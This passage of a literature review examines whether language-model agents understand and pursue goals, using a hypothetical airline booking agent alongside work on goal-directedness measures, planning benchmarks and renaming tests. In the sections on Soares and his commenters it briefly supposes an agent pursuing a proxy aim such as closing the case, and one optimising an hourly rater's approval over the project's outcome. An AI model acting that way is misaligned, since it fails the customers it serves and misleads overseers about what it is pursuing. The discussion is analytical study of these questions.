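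Goldstein and Levinstein also consider whether a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the variation. This reply is less helpful because almost anything an agent does could be an attempt to please someone, so the hypothesis predicts little. It would also mean that the flight agent cares about the 100 dollars only as long as the customer seems to.

### Persistence in the face of obstacles

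Nate Soares, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, connects goals with success at long tasks in the post *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). Soares says that an AI "wants" an outcome in the behaviourist sense if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacles. An ordinary blender doesn't want to blend apples, but we might talk as though it did if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, whatever was going on inside it.

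The main premise is that a system can reliably succeed at long tasks in a complicated, unpredictable world only if it returns to pursuing the same goal after each obstacle.

Plans for long tasks usually break somewhere, and an agent that drifted toward a different goal each time would seldom reach its original one. Soares therefore considers it almost true by definition that agents that are good at long tasks will behave as though they want things. When Soares made this argument, models were poor at long tasks and showed little of this behavior, and Soares regarded these as more or less the same fact. Coding agents now carry out long projects, so the argument implies that they should behave this way much more.

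Task length matters here only because longer tasks tend to bring more surprises. MAKER's million moves of the Towers of Hanoi therefore provide little evidence about whether an agent wants to reach its goal, since nothing unexpected happens in that puzzle. The study by Duan and colleagues is more relevant because agents in it corrected errors without help and resumed progress toward the goal.

Soares also claims that an agent that steers toward some target need not steer toward the one its developers trained it on or its user asked for. This makes it harder to say that agents understand their users' goals. Evolution favoured humans who left many descendants, but humans ended up wanting good food, warmth and friends, and their invention of birth control made the difference obvious.

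The flight agent could likewise be trying to close the customer's case. This would be hard to notice after the new fare, because a refund both closes the case and gives the customer what they want. After the new rule, an agent trying to close the case would still cancel, while one trying to do what the customer asked would stop and report the problem. Both agents keep going when the first plan fails, so persistence alone would not distinguish them.

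Commenters on the post objected that a system can be very good at working out how to achieve X without wanting X. It will be just as helpful with Y if someone asks about that instead. It can also cope with surprises if the person asks again after each one. One commenter imagined an AI that works on a six-month project while a human rates its actions every hour. It might learn to do whatever the rater will like in the next hour without caring how the project turns out.

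Much of this dispute is about danger. The critics asked whether an AI would have goals that its users could not change with a new prompt, and Soares's argument doesn't establish that it would. An agent handling the flight request would only need a goal that lasts as long as the prompt. One of the critics granted that agents built on language models already reorient toward a target when they meet obstacles. Another participant, more sympathetic to Soares, suggested treating wanting as a matter of degree and asking separately how far people can control it.

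### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantify Dennett's idea by measuring how much better we can predict what a system does if we assume it is pursuing a particular goal than if we guess at random.

They describe the goal by a utility function *U*, which assigns a value to each possible outcome. They don't assume that the system pursues it perfectly. For every level of success that is possible, from the worst to the best, they construct the most random way of behaving that achieves exactly that level. This gives a range of predictions that build in nothing except the goal and a degree of competence. The measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, uses whichever prediction fits best:

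MEG(π, *U*) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( ln π′(*d* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*) ) ]

Here π is how the system actually behaves, π′ is one of the predictions, and the sum runs over the system's decisions. For each decision, *d* is the action taken, *s* is what the system could observe, and *n* is the number of options. E is the average over what the system does. The first logarithm increases with the probability that the prediction gave to the action taken, and the second is the score for random guessing.

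MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and runs one way or the other. It runs toward the cheese 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. For a single decision like this, the predictions all have the form

π′(toward) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

where β says how competently the mouse pursues the cheese. At β = 0 it runs at random, and as β grows it becomes certain to run toward the cheese. The best fit is β = ln 2, which gives 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8, exactly the mouse's actual rate. The rest is arithmetic:

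- The average score of this prediction is 0.8 · ln 0.8 + 0.2 · ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.
- The score for guessing is ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69.
- The mouse's goal-directedness is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

A mouse that always ran toward the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that ran at random would score 0. A mouse that always ran away would also score 0.69, because the cheese's location predicts its behaviour just as well. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative in such cases.

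The same calculation works for a simplified flight agent that only decides whether to change or cancel the booking. Suppose the Friday flight is affordable for half of its customers and too expensive for the other half, and they all make the same request. One utility function rewards the outcome that the customer's condition calls for, and another rewards every cancellation.

| What the agent does | Goal: follow the customer's condition | Goal: cancel the booking |
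|---|---|---|
| Always follows the condition | 0.69 | 0 |
| Follows it 80% of the time, whatever the price | 0.19 | 0 |
| Always cancels | 0 | 0.69 |

The measure separates the agent that always cancels from the one that uses the price, but an agent's score depends on which outcomes the researcher records. If the researcher recorded only whether each booking was changed or cancelled, and not the price, the agent that always follows the condition would score zero, because it changes half of the bookings and cancels the other half. MacDermott and colleagues make a related point that, to measure how goal-directed agents that take instructions are, the utility function must be able to depend on the instruction.

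If Friday had been affordable for every customer in the test, an agent that always changed the flight would have scored 0.69 for following the condition, the same as an agent that checked the price. The two agents behave differently only after the fare rises. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes behaviour only in the situations it covers, and suggest that interventions might separate true goals from others that happen to predict the same behaviour.

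They also tested the measure on a simulated agent that had to cross a small grid while avoiding a cliff. The agent's score fell as they replaced more of its moves with random ones. Its score relative to the environment's reward also fell when they enlarged the target area, even though the agent still behaved optimally. Reaching a larger target is less impressive because more ways of behaving would reach it. Similarly, if most sequences of tool calls led to a booking that the customer would accept, an acceptable booking would be little evidence that the agent had pursued the customer's goal.

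A theorem in the same paper limits what behaviour can reveal about whom or what the agent is acting for. If the agent's calls affect the customer's trip only through the airline's records, the agent must appear at least as goal-directed toward the state of those records as toward the trip. Its behaviour therefore cannot show that it cares whether the customer travels.

MacDermott and colleagues caution against applying the measure to the text a language model writes. If researchers can choose the utility function freely enough, any system that behaves predictably counts as maximally goal-directed toward its own actions. They therefore have to choose outcomes outside the system, and that choice can change the result. This is one reason to doubt that such measures are objective, as the title of *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) suggests. Other researchers instead compare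 what an agent achieves with what its abilities would allow.

### Cognition taken at face value

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think that philosophers have made the question too hard. In their view, when people ask ChatGPT to help plan a weekend in Paris, it understands the request and suggests what to do and in what order. They treat this as an ordinary observation that needs no support from a philosophy of mind.

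**Main premise:** when people who interact with a model observe that it understands and answers them, this is strong evidence that it does.

From there, they argue that answering a question is an action, and that actions are evidence of intentions. Anything with intentions has the goal of realizing them, and anything that can choose actions to realize its goals can reason about what to do. On this argument, if the flight agent understood the customer's message and answered it, then it has intentions and goals and can reason about how to achieve them. Cappelen and Dever conclude that models like ChatGPT are "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agents", with beliefs, desires and plans of their own.

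Proponents treat an agent's behaviour as evidence of understanding, while accepting that a system could behave as if it understood without understanding. But if we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we reasonably suspect him, even though he could be innocent. In their view, a sceptic would have to identify something that understanding requires and show that the model lacks it.

This argument depends on how good people are at recognizing minds. Cappelen and Dever put our accuracy at well over 99%. We hardly ever think that a refrigerator has beliefs or that a person has none. The early chatbot ELIZA fooled some people, but not for long.

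This track record isn't very reassuring about language models. Nearly all the easy successes involve people, animals and household objects, which differ in obvious ways. A language model has learned from human writing to produce the kind of sentences we normally take as signs of understanding. Cappelen and Dever consider the possibility that we recognize people and merely infer that they have minds. They answer that we also attribute mental states to fictional creatures that look nothing like us. But fiction writers decide that those creatures have minds, so our judgements about them can't be wrong in the way our judgements about language models can.

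Cappelen and Dever also discuss models' strange mistakes. In a well-known puzzle, a farmer has to take a fox, a chicken and a bag of grain across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. When they changed the puzzle so that everything fitted in the boat at once, ChatGPT still gave the long solution with several crossings. It gave the sensible answer after they told it to read carefully and not assume it had seen the puzzle before. They compare such mistakes with those of eight-year-olds, who ignore questions and make things up but obviously have beliefs and plans.

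The comparison with children is fair up to a point, but it makes the view hard to test, because success counts as evidence of understanding while failure often doesn't count against it. Cappelen and Dever allow that a failure could be so extreme, and so hard to explain, that it would undermine the attribution of understanding. Their view suggests that the agent should recognize that the new fare of 135 dollars is over the limit. If it starts to book the seat anyway, a reminder should normally correct it. An agent that kept booking seats over the limit after several clear reminders would be a real problem for their view.

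Cappelen and Dever also explain how a model could have come to have aims. A heart's purpose is to pump blood because natural selection favoured hearts that did so. They think training can similarly give a model an aim, such as producing true statements, because it keeps the network settings that score well and weakens the others. This doesn't explain how an agent acquires the particular aim of moving one customer to Friday, which has to come from the conversation.

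Jacob Andreas's *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) offers an explanation of that step, but its conclusion is much more modest. People write with goals in mind, so a model that infers a writer's goals can better predict the next word. Andreas argues that models do infer such goals, and that these inferences then influence what the models write, much as a person's intentions would. He claims only that a model can simulate goal-directed behaviour in some contexts, not that it has goals of its own.

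On Andreas's account, the flight agent responds sensibly to the new fare if its input leads it to continue as a competent travel agent would. If the earlier conversation reads like the work of a careless travel agent, the same model might book the seat for 135 dollars, even though it can do the subtraction. Cappelen and Dever would describe this booking as a mistake by an agent that has a goal, while on Andreas's account the model may have accurately simulated a careless travel agent.

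An interpretationist might accept Andreas's account of the mechanism and still say that something in the conversation has a goal. A simulated travel agent meets the interpretationist's definition of having a goal if it makes real calls to the airline's database and its supposed goal predicts those calls despite repeated surprises. The goal would then belong to the simulated travel agent, and the underlying model might have no goal involving flights.

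### Goals stored as readable text

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make the case for "language agents", systems in which a program stores a language model's observations, goals and plans as ordinary sentences and feeds them back when the model has to act. Well-known examples are the inhabitants of Smallville, a simulated town, who use such records to plan their days.

The main premise is that a stored sentence counts as a desire, belief or intention if it plays the same role in producing behaviour as that state does in us.

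In the flight agent, a file might contain three entries:

```
goal:   Friday if it costs at most 100 dollars extra;
        otherwise cancel and refund
facts:  the cheapest Friday seat would cost 85 dollars extra
plan:   change the flight once the customer agrees
```

The model reads this file before every call. According to the argument, the first entry works as a desire because it determines which outcomes the agent tries to bring about. The second works as a belief because the agent uses it to decide how to achieve those outcomes and replaces it when a new search result comes in. The third works as an intention because the agent follows it until it has reason to reconsider. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such agents plausibly have beliefs and desires, and also argue that they may even have wellbeing.

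This argument relies less than the others on guessing what the agent wants, because anyone can read the entries. The file can also persist between sessions, which would answer the worry that agents have no lasting memory.

One objection is that labeling a sentence "goal" doesn't make it one. The program can guarantee that the model receives the sentence, but not that the model acts on it. The model might ignore the file and follow habits from its training, or it might give the same weight to an irrelevant sentence elsewhere in its input.

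Defenders can answer that the architecture includes the model as well as the file. Developers train these models to follow what they read, so a sentence under "goal" normally affects what the agent does. It doesn't have to do so every time, since people also fail to act on their desires. This is a reasonable answer, but it has to be tested by experiment for each agent, because a diagram of the program doesn't show how the text affects behavior.

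An experimenter could easily test this by keeping the fare at 420 dollars and raising the limit in the file from 100 to 150. If the first entry works as a desire, the agent should go ahead with the Friday flight at the higher limit. If the agent offers a refund at both limits, something other than that entry determines its choice.

The new fare also makes the entries conflict. The goal now requires a refund, but the old plan is still to change the flight once the customer agrees. An agent that uses the entries as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe should correct the price and then rewrite the plan. After the new rule, it should also notice that no plan would achieve the goal, and tell the customer. If it carries out the old plan instead, the third entry is functioning as an instruction and the first has no effect.

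## The case that they do not, or that the question has no objective answer

People who doubt that agents understand their goals disagree about what is missing. Subbarao Kambhampati's research group at Arizona State University has argued that language models recall text that looks like a plan instead of planning. The philosophers Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye deny that models have the intentions they would need to mean anything by what they write. The philosopher Keith Frankish accepts that chatbots have many beliefs but thinks they have only one basic desire. Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard think nobody can objectively measure whether a system has a goal.

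### Recalling a plan instead of making one

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) divides planning into two parts. A planner needs to know the available actions, their preconditions and effects, and the recipes that people usually follow. It also has to assemble this knowledge into a working sequence in which no step spoils a later one. Kambhampati and colleagues think that models are good at the first part but can't do the second. They say a model reconstructs something similar to the plans in its training text, a process they call approximate retrieval, without checking how the actions interact.

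A wedding plan can look complete on paper even if its steps don't fit together, and the problem is easy to miss when nobody carries out the plan. Kambhampati and colleagues mention a wave of travel guides, written mostly by language models, that disappointed buyers who had taken them for usable plans.

Two friends with separate bookings might ask the flight agent to move them both to the same Friday flight, or else keep them both on Wednesday. If the Friday flight has only one free seat, the agent can move either friend but not both. An agent that recalls the usual steps for a change and goes through them twice will split the friends up, while one that checks how the two changes interact will count the free seats before moving anyone.

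The evidence in 2024 was fairly strong. On average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. Models did better when researchers relaxed the problems so that actions no longer interfered with one another, as one would expect if assembling the plan was the hard part. They did worse when the researchers renamed the actions and objects. GPT-4 couldn't reliably check solutions either. When it criticized its own answers to graph-colouring problems, its results got worse because it rejected correct answers it had already found.

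Kambhampati and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. A model takes the same amount of time to produce each piece of text, so a one-word answer to a very hard logical question gets no more computation than a one-word answer to an easy one. This reason applies much less to a model that first writes pages of intermediate text, since it can write more for a harder problem.

They think the enthusiasm for agents comes largely from confusing acting with planning. The flight agent that cancels first can act, but its calls don't lead to the desired state. They still think models can be useful for suggesting candidate plans, translating between formats, helping users spell out vague requests, and helping experts write down the preconditions and effects of actions, as long as a separate program checks the plans.

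The newest models in that paper were from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Later in 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first of the so-called reasoning models, which write a long intermediate text before they answer. In training, these models attempt many problems, a program checks their final answers, and the developers make successful attempts more likely. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, describe this as compiling the checker's signal into the model. They accept that this training makes models much better at guessing solutions, but they object to calling the intermediate text reasoning.

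The group's best evidence comes from models trained to imitate the steps of a search algorithm, because a program can check each step. Many of the steps broke the algorithm's rules, for instance by removing items from a list that didn't contain them, but some runs with such errors still ended in the right answer. For *Beyond Semantics*, the group trained models from scratch on formal problems. Replacing the correct intermediate steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones didn't make the models perform worse, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports.

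If the flight agent writes "Friday costs 85 dollars more, which is within the limit" before a tool call, that sentence may not be why it made the call. Kambhampati and colleagues don't extend this doubt to tool calls, because the calls and their results must mean something outside the model. The calls are therefore better evidence of an agent's planning than the commentary around them.

By 2026, Kambhampati was making a weaker claim. He told Quanta Magazine that what reasoning models do falls somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching. He thought most of the time they probably don't learn the algorithm for a task, and can follow steps only up to a limit he calls the inference horizon. In the same article, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed similar criticism from researchers at Apple, saying it rested on a training quirk of now-obsolete models.

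The 2024 claim that models can't plan has not held up. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 newly generated planning problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, against 234 for the best conventional planner, and solved only a few fewer when the researchers replaced all the names with random strings. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results on smaller questions, such as which actions are possible in a given state, where most of the models tested scored below 65%. It would be odd for the same model to write long valid plans but fail these smaller questions, so the gap probably has a lot to do with which models each team tested.

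Kambhampati suggests that reasoning models stitch remembered pieces together, so Gemini's plans could still be a kind of retrieval. But some of the valid plans in the study by Corrêa and colleagues ran to more than 200 steps, and the program that checked them would have rejected any plan in which one step spoiled a later one. If stitching produces plans like that for new problems, it does what the 2024 paper said only planning could do. The remaining objection concerns how models produce their plans and how far one can trust them, since nothing guarantees that the next plan will be valid.

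The retrieval view remains a good explanation of success on routine requests, such as an ordinary flight change. The two friends' request and the airline's new rule ending refunds are better tests, because in both cases the usual steps give the wrong result.

An agent that plans well might still not understand its goal in every sense. Conventional planning programs handle interactions between actions perfectly, but hardly anyone thinks that a program planning a delivery wants the parcel to arrive.

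### Whether a model can intend anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue as follows:

1. Words that someone produces have a literal meaning only if the producer has certain intentions and beliefs about them.
2. Language models can't have those intentions and beliefs.
3. Therefore, what language models write has no meaning.

They support the first premise with sentences such as "A bat is stuck in the window." If a woman says this because she thinks she sees the animal, she has said something about an animal, even if everyone else sees a cricket bat and thinks she means that. They then extend the point to all words, arguing that any string of letters could mean anything in some possible language, so a speaker has to latch on to the conventions of a particular one.

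The intention doesn't have to be conscious. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe an implicit intention as a connection from an internal representation to behaviour. The woman intends to talk about the animal if her thought about the animal explains why she says the sentence.

They have several reasons for the second premise. Before a model processes text, a program cuts it into chunks that often don't match words or other units of meaning, and replaces each with a number. "Bat" gets the same number whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. Nothing in the numbers marks them as standing for language rather than, say, proteins. Training teaches the model to predict the next chunk, so if it intended anything, it would intend to make that prediction. On this view, readers supply the meaning themselves, as they would if an ant's trail in the sand happened to look like a sentence.

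For the flight agent, the second premise matters more than the conclusion. If the model has no representation of Friday or the $100 limit that could explain its tool calls, it doesn't intend to get the customer onto a Friday flight.

The argument about "bat" is the weakest of these. The word starts with the same code in every sentence, but each layer of the network adds information from the surrounding words. By the later layers, the numbers for "bat" in a sentence about caves differ from those in a sentence about cricket. The shared starting code therefore can't show that the model lacks the concepts of the two kinds of bat, although the later difference doesn't show that it has them.

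Hattiangadi and Schoubye write about text, and their first premise doesn't carry over to tool calls. If a call to cancel booking K7Q2MD reaches the airline's software, it cancels that booking whether or not anyone reads or interprets it. The software determines what the call does, so nobody's intention has to, and the call's significance can't come from readers. But a call can have a definite effect without any intention behind it, since a cat walking across a keyboard could also cancel a booking.

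Tools also bring the agent into contact with the things its words refer to. When the fare in its input rises from 370 to 420 dollars, it does so because the airline raised the price. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller objected earlier that models have no causal contact with things, only with text about them. That objection is harder to make against an agent that looks up live prices.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue against Lederman and Mahowald by imagining a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on them would learn the same thing and write the same sentences as a model trained on English. They conclude that what a model writes doesn't depend on what the words mean.

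Now suppose that "cancel" in that language means what "change" means in English, and vice versa. The airline has two tools with neutral names, A for changing a flight and B for cancelling it, and an agent learns which to use from whether customers get what they asked for. The English-speaking agent learns to answer "please cancel" with B, and the other agent learns to answer it with A. What they do now depends on what the words mean. This applies only to agents that learn from results, but developers do train agents that way. Cheng and colleagues, for example, rewarded their model for correct travel bookings, so its training involved more than predicting text.

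All this makes the second premise a matter for experiment, though it doesn't prove that the agent has intentions. By Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own definition, the flight agent has an implicit intention if something inside the model represents the customer's condition and explains the agent's tool calls. Researchers have to look for that in the model's activations, and facts about how a program splits up text can't rule it out beforehand.

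### Many beliefs and one desire

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, is more generous to chatbots, adopting Dennett's intentional stance and accepting that a chatbot has beliefs if attributing them helps to predict what it will write. In Frankish's example, ChatGPT 3.5 answered questions about the novelist Balzac's wedding and worked out that a fan who wanted to see where Balzac married should go to Berdychiv, in Ukraine. Frankish thinks one could have predicted these answers only by assuming that ChatGPT believed Balzac had married there.

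Frankish calls chatbots "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have plenty of beliefs but almost no desires. Taking the intentional stance means attributing to a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs, and a chatbot has no needs that it could meet by informing or advising anyone. Frankish argues that a single desire is enough to predict everything a chatbot writes, the desire to play the "chat game", in which the player receives text from an unknown source and has to respond in a way that would count as cooperative in a human conversation. Any other desire the chatbot has, such as to produce a particular sentence, only serves that one.

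If people only talked, one could describe them as playing the chat game too, but their talk is part of a larger pattern of behaviour. Someone who says that they want to fly on Friday also pays for the ticket, packs a bag and goes to the airport, and a desire to converse doesn't explain all of that. Frankish notes that the chat game has no non-verbal moves, such as bringing things. It also has no steps that lead from perception into the game or from the game to action in the world.

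An agent with tools has something like each of these. A search adds the current fare to the conversation, and another tool call changes the booking. So by Frankish's standard, whether the agent has further desires depends on whether attributing them makes its behaviour easier to predict.

For some tool calls, assuming that the agent wants to meet the customer's goal probably does help us predict what it will do. Suppose the airline's reply to a change call gets lost, and the agent looks up the booking again before it retries. The customer never sees this lookup, so a desire to give cooperative replies gives us little reason to expect it. A desire for the customer to end up with exactly one Friday seat does give us a reason. Frankish could extend the game to cover tool calls and define playing well as getting customers what they asked for. But then wanting to play well and wanting to meet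 the customer's goal would predict the same calls, and it would no longer be clear what someone denies by saying that the agent only wants to play well.

The argument from needs is also weaker than it looks. Frankish says that a chess computer wants to play chess, although it has no needs either. If a system without needs can want to play a game, a lack of needs can't be what stops the agent from wanting a particular result. The lack of needs is a better reason to doubt that the agent cares about the customer as a friend would, which is closer to what people ordinarily mean by wanting something for someone.

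### Mice without cheese

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard question what anyone could measure when trying to measure goal-directedness. They start with MacDermott and colleagues' measure of how well a goal predicts behaviour. Some of their examples reveal problems only with this measure and similar ones.

If the mouse is in a grid that contains no cheese, every route is worth the same. Assuming that the mouse wants cheese then predicts its movements no better than guessing, so the mouse scores 0 whether it searches every corner or wanders about. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get in this grid, so the score doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal.

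The same thing happens to a person who searches the house for keys they left at the office. They can't find the keys at home, but they are obviously looking for them. The remedy is to test the mouse where there is cheese to find, and to treat a score of 0 in an empty grid as uninformative. For the flight agent, this means leaving out cases in which no call could affect whether the customer gets what they asked for.

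In another version, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it runs. A mouse that collects black holes then behaves no differently from one that moves at random. MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system can't count as directed toward something it can't affect, which seems to rule out counting this mouse as directed toward the black hole. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that the result depends on how the researcher models the situation. All routes are equal if the researcher records only where the mouse ended up, but if the researcher also records how soon it got there, a mouse that always took the shortest route could get a high score.

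A low score may also reflect a lack of ability. A small model may fail at a task where a large one succeeds, even if both are equally directed toward the goal. To account for this, Tom Everitt and colleagues, cited by Rajcic and Søgaard, propose measuring an agent's abilities separately and comparing its behaviour with the best those abilities allow. If the flight agent calculates the extra cost correctly 80% of the time as a standalone task, following the customer's condition 80% of the time may be the best it can do. If it always calculates the cost correctly, the same 80% suggests that something other than the customer's goal is influencing its behaviour.

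With this correction, a stone lying still would pass the test, because it is doing everything a stone can do to reach the cheese. The test therefore has to give the agent a real choice between pursuing the goal and doing something else.

Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that technical problems of this kind would be easy to address. Their case against objectivity rests on the others.

### Which goal, and whose

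Suppose a mouse always runs to a piece of cheese. It might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It might want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. More generally, Rajcic and Søgaard ask how we can tell whether a system is directed toward a state that meets conditions *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, or toward one that also meets a further condition *p*ₙ₊₁. No formula avoids this problem, because someone has to describe the goal before measuring how well it predicts behaviour.

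An experiment can distinguish any two descriptions that imply different behaviour in some situation. If bread replaces the cheese, a mouse that is merely hungry will still come. If the fare rises to 420 dollars, an agent that just wants a Friday seat for the customer will act differently from one that respects the limit. But there is always another description to rule out, so no finite set of experiments leaves exactly one.

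That is true of people as well. A customer who asks for a Friday flight may want to fly that day, or may want to be at a wedding on Saturday and not care how they get there. A travel agent seldom needs to find out which. A sensible way to handle the granularity problem is to measure goal-directedness relative to a purpose. An airline needs to know whether its agent keeps to the customer's limit and stops when neither outcome is possible. It can test both without deciding whether the agent wants the customer in an aisle seat.

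A measure of this kind depends on researchers' choices, but it isn't a matter of opinion. Whether a bridge is strong enough likewise depends on what will cross it, and engineers can still get the answer wrong. Once researchers have stated the goal, the outcomes they record and the alternatives open to the agent, anyone can repeat the calculation. Rajcic and Søgaard accept such measures as useful tools if researchers state their assumptions and use them in suitable settings. They reject the idea that the score reveals a property the system has regardless of who is modelling it and how.

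The last example has two mice in one grid. Each can smell the cheese and observe the other's decision, and they decide at the same moment. Each decision therefore depends on the other, so a diagram of the causes contains a loop, which the usual mathematics of such diagrams doesn't allow. The problem gets worse if the mice compete. When one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, which depends on what the first mouse expects the second to think. Game theory offers ways to handle this, but they require assumptions about what the mice know and whether they cooperate, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable.

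Agents do meet this situation, as when two of them try to book the last Friday seat for different customers, or when a customer's answer depends on how the agent presents the offer. Part of the problem goes away because calls and replies come one after another, so a diagram that shows each step separately contains no circle. Test designers can also hold the other party fixed by running the agent against the same simulated customer many times. The result then describes how the agent behaves with that customer, and it might behave differently with a craftier one. Rajcic and Søgaard admit that failing to measure something doesn't show that it isn't there. The example of the two mice shows only that a full calculation may be out of reach, and there may still be something to calculate.

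Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system would settle the question, because different systems can pursue the same goal by quite different internal means. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. But this test is unusually hard, because the classifier has to find a pattern that all the networks share. A researcher who studies the flight agent can instead compare the same model's activations when the limit is 100 dollars and when it is 150.

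They also argue that a goal may lie partly outside the system. A mouse that looks for something yellow can be excellent at finding cheese without representing cheese. They cite work on mice whose brain cells keep track of progress through a task, which suggests that an animal can reach a goal without representing it separately. If so, failing to find a goal represented inside a model wouldn't prove that the model has none. It would still be good evidence of a goal if researchers found such a representation and changing it changed the tool calls as expected.

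### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement between these sceptics and the people who credit agents with goals comes down to five questions:

- Does an agent plan as well when the wording changes? If it recalls plans, new names for the tools or an unusual phrasing of the request should do a lot of damage. If it plans from what the actions do, they should do little.
- Does it use what it knows? An agent can have both the fare and the limit in its input and act on neither. Cappelen and Dever would forgive an occasional lapse of this kind, while for an interpretationist frequent lapses would count against the goal itself.
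- Does anything inside the model represent the goal and steer the calls? Hattiangadi and Schoubye require this for an intention, interpretationists don't, and Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone could identify it.
- How much of the work does the harness do? Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini count the stored goals and plans as part of the agent's mind. Kambhampati's group gives the credit for a correct plan to the program that checks it.
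- What does success show? Soares takes success at long, unpredictable tasks as a sign that a system wants something. On the retrieval view, success shows little unless the usual steps would have failed.

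## Does planning survive a change of names?

The airline could rename `change_flight` to `tool_7f` and `cancel_booking` to `tool_2c` without changing what either tool does. An agent that chooses calls for their effects could still handle the flight request, while one that had only learned that "change" tends to follow "search" would fail. Kambhampati's group used this idea to support the view that models recall plans instead of making them, and other researchers have since repeated the test on much better models.

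### The logic of the test

In the classical formulation, names make no difference to which plans work. Suppose a function *f* gives every action, fact and object a new name, and never gives two of them the same one. A state *s* contains all the preconditions of an action *a* exactly when the renamed state *f*(*s*) contains all the preconditions of *f*(*a*). The effects correspond in the same way. Applying this one step at a time gives

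*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ is a valid plan for the original problem ⇔ *f*(*a*₁), …, *f*(*a*ₙ) is a valid plan for the renamed one

The two versions therefore have the same shortest plans and dead ends. A conventional planner doesn't use the meanings of names, so it does equally well on both.

Most of these tests use Blocksworld, a toy problem in which a hand moves blocks one at a time to build given stacks. This is the action of picking up a block, first in the usual words and then in the disguised vocabulary of *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024):

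```
pick-up x
  preconditions: x is clear; x is on the table; hand is empty
  makes true:    holding x
  makes false:   x is clear; x is on the table; hand is empty

attack x
  preconditions: province x; planet x; harmony
  makes true:    pain x
  makes false:   province x; planet x; harmony
```

The renamed version contains all the information needed to plan. But readers of the original already know that a hand holding one block can't pick up another, while readers of the renamed one have to work out the same constraint from the rules.

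Some disguises use real words with misleading meanings, like the one above, and others use random strings. Random strings are a cleaner test because they don't contradict the tool's description. If a tool called "cancel" was described as changing flights, a sensible person might suspect a mistake in the documentation and hesitate to use it.

If a model does worse after the renaming, the old names must have been helping it. It may still have been planning, since a planner can also benefit from clear names.

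### From almost no success to a small loss

The idea of disguising a planning problem is older than language models. Drew McDermott created Mystery, a disguised problem about vehicles that deliver cargo with limited fuel. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) applied the idea to Blocksworld. GPT-3 solved none of 600 tasks with misleading names and one of 600 with random names.

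*PlanBench* (2022), a benchmark from Kambhampati's group, later added results for GPT-4. The model solved 26 of 600 Blocksworld tasks when the names were misleading and 12 when they were random. The researchers concluded that its success with the original names probably came from pattern matching, because renaming shouldn't have hurt real reasoning.

*Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* reports the clearest case of recall. Its language model, trained specifically to write plans, solved none of the disguised tasks. The model tended to ignore the new vocabulary and write the original Blocksworld actions, so it had evidently learned specific phrases along with whatever it had learned about planning.

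Reasoning models did much better. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that, on tasks with at most five blocks, OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the plain versions, 52.8% of those with misleading names and 37.3% of those with random strings.

The best comparison with conventional planners is still the study by Corrêa and colleagues. It used 45 tasks in each of eight domains, including some Blocksworld tasks with hundreds of blocks. Each model got one attempt per task and no tools. The conventional planners, including the widely used LAMA and the competition winner Scorpion Maidu, had 30 minutes per task.

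| | Solved with plain names, of 360 | Solved with random strings | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 solved almost the same number of plain tasks, but DeepSeek-R1 lost more than three times as large a share when the names changed. So a model's performance on plain tasks doesn't show how much its planning depends on the wording.

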